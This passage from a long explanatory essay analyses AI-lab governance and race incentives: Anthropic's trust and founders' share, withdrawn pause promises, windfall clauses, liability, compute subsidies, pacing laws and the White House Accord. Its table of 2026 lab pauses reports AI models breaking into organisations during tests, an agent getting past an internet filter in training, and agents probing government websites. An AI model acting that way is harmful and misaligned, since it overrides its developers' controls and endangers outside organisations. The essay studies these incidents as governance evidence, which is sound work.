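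The founders might still prevail, as thezvi concludes from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees vote on certain matters through Class E shares, which pay no dividends. Almost all of these shares go to employees who have pledged shares to charity, in proportion to their pledges. Altman needed a staff revolt to defeat his board, but a chief executive of Anthropic with enough support from colleagues might be able to do so under the company's own rules.

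Critics doubted the trust's independence long before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later examined the legal documents and found how large a vote stockholders would need, but its author remained concerned. The power to overrule the trust now seems to have shifted toward the founders, who are harder for outside investors to pressure but are also the people the trust may need to restrain.

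The founders' share was added late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds no such share in the first. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, it follows the votes of the ordinary shares. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the share has no expiry date but lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, which, with the founders' share, gives them about 61% together.

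Even after the founders leave, shareholders will find it hard to replace the board, because its members will then serve three-year terms and be elected in three separate groups, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

A trust can also hold a power without using it fully. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust were a majority of the board. One director left in May, and by the count of Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, the trust's appointees then held three of six seats. Kingston also noted that the AI safety experts among the original trustees had left. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, the four trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI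 safety body. Its members may be excellent judges of a scandal or a conflict of interest, but they would probably depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model was safe.

### Do controlling owners take more care?

Anthropic's founders are close to being the kind of controlling owners who, in Hanson's view, would consider outcomes that share prices don't reflect. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but their control doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own. Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and keep their influence over the controlling vote.

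Each founder sold about 1.4% of their shares in the offering and kept around 238 million, according to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those shares were worth about $23 billion at the first day's closing price, and the founder would keep $4.6 billion of that after the pledge. If a three-month delay costs the company $6 billion, as in the earlier example, each founder's stake falls by about $79 million, but $63 million of that would have gone to charity. The founder personally loses $16 million out of $4.6 billion, and most people would give up that share of their wealth for even a small improvement in their chance of survival.

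So greed alone gives these founders little reason to refuse a delay. Fear of a less careful rival gives them a stronger reason, and holding the deciding vote doesn't reduce that fear. They may also want the shares to rise so they can give more away.

Anthropic's record before the listing offers some evidence. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed decisions that he thought made Anthropic look like any other racing lab, including its enormous computing deals and its spending on automated research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces Amodei's reply, a list of safety decisions that had cost the company money. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, which Amodei thinks probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. He says its filters against biological weapons research block so much legitimate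 work that competitors use this as a selling point. The company also refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms and recently put shares worth about 5% of the company into a public benefit fund.

thezvi accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic's hand in several cases. They fit Hanson's argument, though they can't confirm it. Anthropic made them before the founders' share took effect and before it had public shareholders to disappoint. The better test will come when a safety decision would visibly lower the share price.

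Voting control lets an owner ignore the market, but it doesn't determine what the owner does with that freedom. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes with less than 15% of the shares, and no foundation or trust can overrule him. That control has let him keep investing in virtual reality despite investors' complaints, though Meta has lost more than $60 billion on it since 2020. He could also spend billions on safety testing. According to Legal 500, Meta announced in October 2026 that it would issue new non-voting shares, which would help preserve his control, and a shareholder challenged the plan in court.

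Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes in Alphabet, its parent company, though they own a much smaller share of its stock. The founders of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, spent years asking for a separate legal structure so that one corporation would not control a very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended those talks. DeepMind today has internal safety committees, but no outside body can appoint or remove its managers.

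Elon Musk controls xAI through his special voting shares in SpaceX. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC later reported. The change attracted little attention, and investors kept funding the company. Musk has warned about extinction from AI for longer than most of his rivals, so xAI is some evidence against the idea that owners who worry about AI will bind themselves.

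### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Labs have also made promises about particular dangers. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic listed abilities that would make a model dangerous, set out the safeguards each would require and promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. The idea was to make these decisions before a valuable model was waiting for release.

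Anthropic has relaxed the policy close to a deadline. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it removed from those rules the requirement to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff. The change may have reflected a realistic view of what the company could achieve, but it also meant Anthropic did not have to delay the model until security improved.

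Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed the general promise to pause. The company would now consider delaying development if it had a clear lead over its rivals and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy also replaced the firm commitments with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors kept going. The company argued that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

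Critics argue that a promise to pause is useful only if it binds a company when it would rather continue. Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the promise in 2023, when the dangers it covered seemed distant, and withdrew the promise as those dangers got closer. Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Calvin also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says is weaker than the main policy and has no binding rules for models Anthropic uses internally.

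California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish. They may change it, but must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. A side effect is that labs have a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking a promise. A weak promise that the state can enforce may still be better than a strong one that the company can drop, but the company writes both.

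### When every promise depends on somebody else

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Critics thought the provision would encourage a race to the bottom. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had similarly written that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

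Such a condition can make sense for a single firm. Suppose that a model could help criminals attack hospitals. The first lab to release one without safeguards causes 100 units of harm, but every later lab that does the same adds only 10, because the criminals already have what they need. Safeguards cost each lab 20 units in lost sales. A lab that cares about everyone would keep its safeguards as long as its rivals did, since giving up 20 units of sales would prevent 100 units of harm. Once a rival dropped its safeguards, the lab's own would prevent only 10 units of harm, and it could reasonably conclude that they were no longer worth the lost sales.

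Suppose five labs make this promise. None may drop its safeguards first, so all five could stay careful for years. But each has to judge its rivals' safeguards from the outside, and each would save money by finding them inadequate. If every release has a 5% chance of looking unsafe to a rival when it is actually fine, and each lab releases six models a year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰). A lab that reacts to a false alarm by dropping its safeguards releases a model that really is unsafe, which permits the other four to do the same. If they do, the harm comes to 140 units, although every lab kept its promise. Keeping their safeguards unconditionally would have lost the five labs a total of 100 units of sales and prevented all of that harm.

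OpenAI's conditions would catch some of these mistakes, particularly the requirement to announce a change, which gives the accused rival a chance to answer. But OpenAI would still have an interest in what it concludes about the rival.

The reasoning is also much weaker when the danger is an AI system escaping its developer's control than when it is criminal misuse. A criminal needs only one unsafe system, so a second adds little danger. But every unsafe system adds its own risk of escape, so one lab's caution still helps when the others are careless, as it does in Gan's model.

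Anthropic's condition fails in a different way, because at most one lab can have a clear lead. If every lab promised to pause only when it was clearly ahead, the promise would bind nobody in a close race, which is when Armstrong and colleagues found the leader most tempted to cut safety. In a race with a wide gap, it would bind at most the leader, which could already be careful with less risk of being overtaken.

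Anthropic's offer to pause if the other frontier labs verifiably do so has a similar weakness. If every frontier lab made the same offer, they could all pause or all keep racing while each waited for the others to stop first, and either way none would break its word.

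## What would change the incentives for every firm at once?

If a lab will be careful only when its rivals are too, someone has to require its rivals to be careful, and a rule that covers every lab could do this. Proposed rules differ in which part of a firm's decision they change.

| What changes | Proposals | Effect on a firm deciding whether to hurry |
|---|---|---|
| The prize for being first | Profit-sharing pledges, taxes on extreme profits | Winning is worth less compared with losing |
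| The firm's share of the harm | Strict liability, punitive damages, compulsory insurance | Accidents cost the firm more |
| The cost of safety | Subsidies, cheaper computing power | The firm gives up less by being careful |
| The freedom to go faster | Waiting periods, required safety cases, limits on training | Going beyond the limit is illegal |

### Sharing the prize

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed the profit-sharing pledge that Bova and colleagues later added to the race model. AI firms would sign it as a contract, long before any of them was close to earning extreme profits. The rates work like income tax brackets, but they depend on how large the firm's profits are compared with the output of the whole world:

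| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion a year. The promise is cheap if the firm makes it early. It costs about $650 million for a firm in 2019 that has a 1% chance of such profits and discounts the future at 10% a year. That is roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

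O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread the wealth. The pledge could also make a race safer by lowering enmity, but the original brackets are too low to help much. The firm in the example gives away just under 10% of its profits. Even if every firm valued the donations as highly as its own money, enmity would fall only from 1 to 0.9. With five firms and public capabilities, the risk in the earlier table would fall from 75% to 72%. Enmity would fall by nearly half only if one firm's profits approached world output. A clause meant to slow a race needs much higher rates. If none of the five firms knew any firm's capability, they would all take full precautions only if they pledged at least 70% of the prize.

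Firms might still sign if, as Bova and colleagues suggest, the clause took effect only once every competitor had joined, so that no firm gave up anything alone. In their model, firms often gain by joining. They gain most when the race is most dangerous, because a share of a prize that survives is worth more than a whole prize that probably won't survive. Firms that later learn who is ahead seldom want to leave.

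But the winner could break the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about both accounting tricks and open defiance, and think careful drafting would solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's cap on profits, a similar promise by one firm, lasted about six years.

An alternative is to tax the winner. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a pledge needs only the firms' consent, can send money across borders and leaves governments free to tax as well. A tax would be harder to escape, but its effect on the race depends on what the losers keep. If they keep nothing, a selfish firm's enmity stays at 1 and the tax doesn't slow the race. If they keep profitable businesses, taxing only the winner's extra profit can greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the prize by two-thirds without changing the rest of each lab's value lowers the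 modeled chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

### Charging firms for the harm

Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care. A lab that follows normal industry practice may therefore pay nothing after a terrible accident, so it has little reason to invent better precautions. Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to delay a release if no precaution is good enough.

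Strict liability still can't make a firm pay more than it has. To get around this judgment-proof problem, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging firms for a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages for near misses. A near miss is an accident that a firm can afford to pay for but that could easily have been far worse.

Suppose that releasing a model has a 5% chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of damage. Nobody could collect compensation for the catastrophe.

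- expected damages for the near miss: 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million
- expected harm from the catastrophe: 0.0001 × $50 trillion = $5 billion

To make the firm take the second amount into account, a court would have to add $100 billion in punitive damages for each near miss ($5 billion ÷ 0.05).

A court would find it very hard to estimate how close an accident had come to a catastrophe. The award in this example is also a thousand times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation to work at this scale. But even a rough estimate would be useful, because a penalty ten times too small would still give the firm a hundred times as much reason for care as the compensation alone.

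Concealment is a more serious problem, because a firm that faces a $100 billion penalty for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. Lawmakers could reduce the penalty for accidents that firms report themselves, but any reduction also weakens the incentive to prevent those accidents.

Dario Amodei wants to keep existing liability law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that new regulation should not weaken liability and that complying with the regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei would hold companies responsible when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is a negligence standard, so it would leave the gap that strict liability is meant to close. thezvi agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

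Compulsory insurance would stop small firms from taking risks when they couldn't pay for the harm, and premiums would rise with the danger if insurers could measure it. At present they mostly can't, and a law requiring insurance that nobody sells would amount to a ban. Sharing the liability is a partial answer. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers. A similar pool for AI would give every lab a financial reason to worry about the least careful one. However, the law caps what nuclear operators pay, so even this arrangement doesn't make them liable for the full cost of the worst accidents.

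### When cheaper computing backfires

Governments could instead make safety cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines the effects of changing the price of computing power. In its model, labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance. Its safety is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one.

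performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive each kind of research is, and α and β measure how quickly more compute improves the results. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as it gets more powerful.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that compute becomes so cheap that two labs each use four times as much for both performance and safety research. Each system's performance doubles. The extra safety research alone would double each lab's odds of avoiding a disaster, but the increase in performance divides those odds by 2^θ. If each lab's odds are initially 9 to 1 and either lab can cause a disaster, the initial overall risk is 19%.

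| θ | Each lab's odds after the price falls | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 19% |
| 2 | 4.5 to 1 | 33% |

Labs would also change how they divide their compute, but Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when they allow for this. If the labs are identical, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous whenever θ is greater than α ÷ β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so it isn't clear whether a government should want compute to be cheap or expensive.

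A government could also subsidise one lab. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can barely compete, so the subsidised lab can be very safe. A small subsidy can reduce safety, because the race continues and the other labs cut safety to keep up. Subsidising the most careful lab usually helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals do. If the lab is only somewhat more worried, the subsidy often makes the outcome worse.

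If the careful lab is instead the one that would suffer more from a disaster, subsidising its less careful rival is often safer. The subsidy relieves the rival of some pressure to cut safety, and the careful lab doesn't cut its own safety much in response. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many selected values but did not prove them in general. The results assume that a lab wants to win the race but gains nothing from advanced AI arriving sooner.

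Compute is awkward to subsidise because a lab can use it for either safety or capabilities. A government could instead pay for something that is useful only for safety, such as safety research that it shares with every lab. Labs would probably respond by going faster, but this would undo only part of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace, and to 66% once they speed up.

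### Putting a limit on speed

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei proposed three steps in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei believed an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

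His rivals quickly agreed, though not always to the same thing. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but then said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding new abilities would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but labs could still use those models to build stronger ones.

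*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) turned the idea into proposals for legislation. The most specific would bar a lab for 60 to 90 days from using a much more capable new model to advance the next one, except for safety work. An expert agency could extend the waiting period.

A waiting period matters most when AI research is speeding itself up. Suppose a lab needs 90 days to build a new model, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by a third. The second takes 60 days and the third 40. The tenth takes just over two days, and all ten take about 265. If the lab has to wait 60 days before each model can help build its successor, and does nothing in the meantime, the nine waits add 540 days. More importantly, the lab can never produce models more often than once every 60 days. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working during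 the wait.

Labs could evade the rule by describing capability research as safety work, and the two overlap enough for them to do this sincerely. Inspectors would also have to see what happens inside the lab. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a satellite can count missiles but can't measure self-improvement, because a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering recipe questions. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the building, but according to thezvi, labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

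Lawmakers could also require a safety case, a detailed argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, before a lab continues training. In the AI Futures Project's version, which Gan describes, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would cap it. This would give labs a reason to compete on safety, since the first lab to learn to control its models could continue training first. Amodei similarly proposes that regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He doesn't specify the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

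The weak point of any such rule is that the lab knows much more about its model than the assessor does. thezvi doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game.

### What labs stopped on their own

Labs did pause some of their work in 2026 without a law to make them do it.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
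|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
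| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models | Less than eight weeks for at least some of the training | An agent got past an internet filter during training |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

The first three pauses came after a failure that the company could hardly ignore. They were short, and they didn't keep new models off the market for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. It gave no end date for the September pause, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November after further training. (The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.)

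Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence that a lab will slow down voluntarily, because no accident forced it. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, planned to add more than 100, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic also barred new frontier models from research on their successors for 14 days, except for safety work, and paused their general release until it was better at detecting misuse.

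Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Gan's estimates suggest a smaller effect. If three labs were level and one fell six weeks behind, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 31%, and the overall chance of catastrophe would fall by roughly one percentage point. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

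Firms kept releasing other frontier models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

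- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies say they are "committed to doing this", but the accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't require them to publish the audits. It also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from hurrying as it did before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but each lab could still choose its own speed.

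Gan's conclusion depends on the labs already knowing how dangerous their work is, but real labs disagree about this. An auditor who convinced a lab's board that the danger was greater than managers had thought could slow the lab down without any speed limit. An independent auditor would be more likely to do so. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason not to upset it. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing the evaluators and charging all the labs for them.

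Binding audit rules such as Illinois's SB 315 at least remove the advantage of skipping the audit. Amodei wants federal law to go further and let regulators block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable. For ordinary faults such as bad legal advice, Tsoy finds that a compulsory minimum level of safety makes companies invest more in safety. But strict rules also reduce their profits, which could slow the adoption of AI or drive a provider out of the market.

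A federal law may become more likely in January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. Trump has been hostile to a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's September essay.

### Why labs can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The US government made a similar claim in 1969, when it sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The carmakers settled. An agreement to slow development can look much the same whether the companies are protecting the public or themselves.

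The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint research and standard-setting more lenient antitrust treatment, with courts weighing the benefits of such projects against the harm to competition. The law firm Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial and advises companies to involve the government. It also warns about trade secrets, private lawsuits and directors' duties to shareholders. Even the accord may create legal problems, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards.

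Congress could remove most of the antitrust obstacle by exempting agreements on safety and the pace of research, but not on prices. It could also impose the limit itself, so the companies would not need an agreement. Until Congress acts, each lab can lawfully slow down on its own, but a public offer to pause if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to collude.

### Rivals abroad

A rule that binds every American lab doesn't bind Chinese ones. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, and he wants an extra year or two for safety. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too or the United States found a way to widen the gap. He therefore supports controls on chip exports and measures against distillation.

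The New Indian Express criticises this plan using the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues. In one of the model's cases, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, the sprint ends in the model because the country behind comes to fear a catastrophe more, not because it loses its supply of chips. Showing China evidence of dangerous incidents might therefore help more than Amodei's essay suggests. Export controls could still gain time, but they also make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is about safety. Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the essay an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

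Countries can reach narrower agreements before they trust each other. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. Amodei's September essay sets out four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level, a limit on self-improvement, would need a way to measure progress that nobody has built yet.

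### Who gains from a slower race, and who has to wait

Critics suspect that the companies asking for regulation want to keep competitors out. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel, because only rich, established firms could afford to comply with the rules. The economist George Stigler similarly argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei proposes checks on AI but none on the officials who would have the power to shut it down.

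Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection, though a firm would still have to meet the rules once it reached the frontier. But a speed limit also helps firms that are behind catch up, because it holds back the leaders. Whether a law protects incumbents depends on its details, since audits and paperwork favor them more than waiting periods do. The race models also raise the possibility that keeping new labs out would make the race safer, but that would be a poor reason to let the existing labs choose who can compete with them.

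A slower pace would also delay new medicines and other benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be 0.75 points. This calculation counts every life equally and leaves out future generations and everything else that AI might improve.

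By this measure, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify waiting a year. But if labs learned nothing about safety in that time, or a less careful lab took the lead, people would lose a year of the benefits and be no safer.
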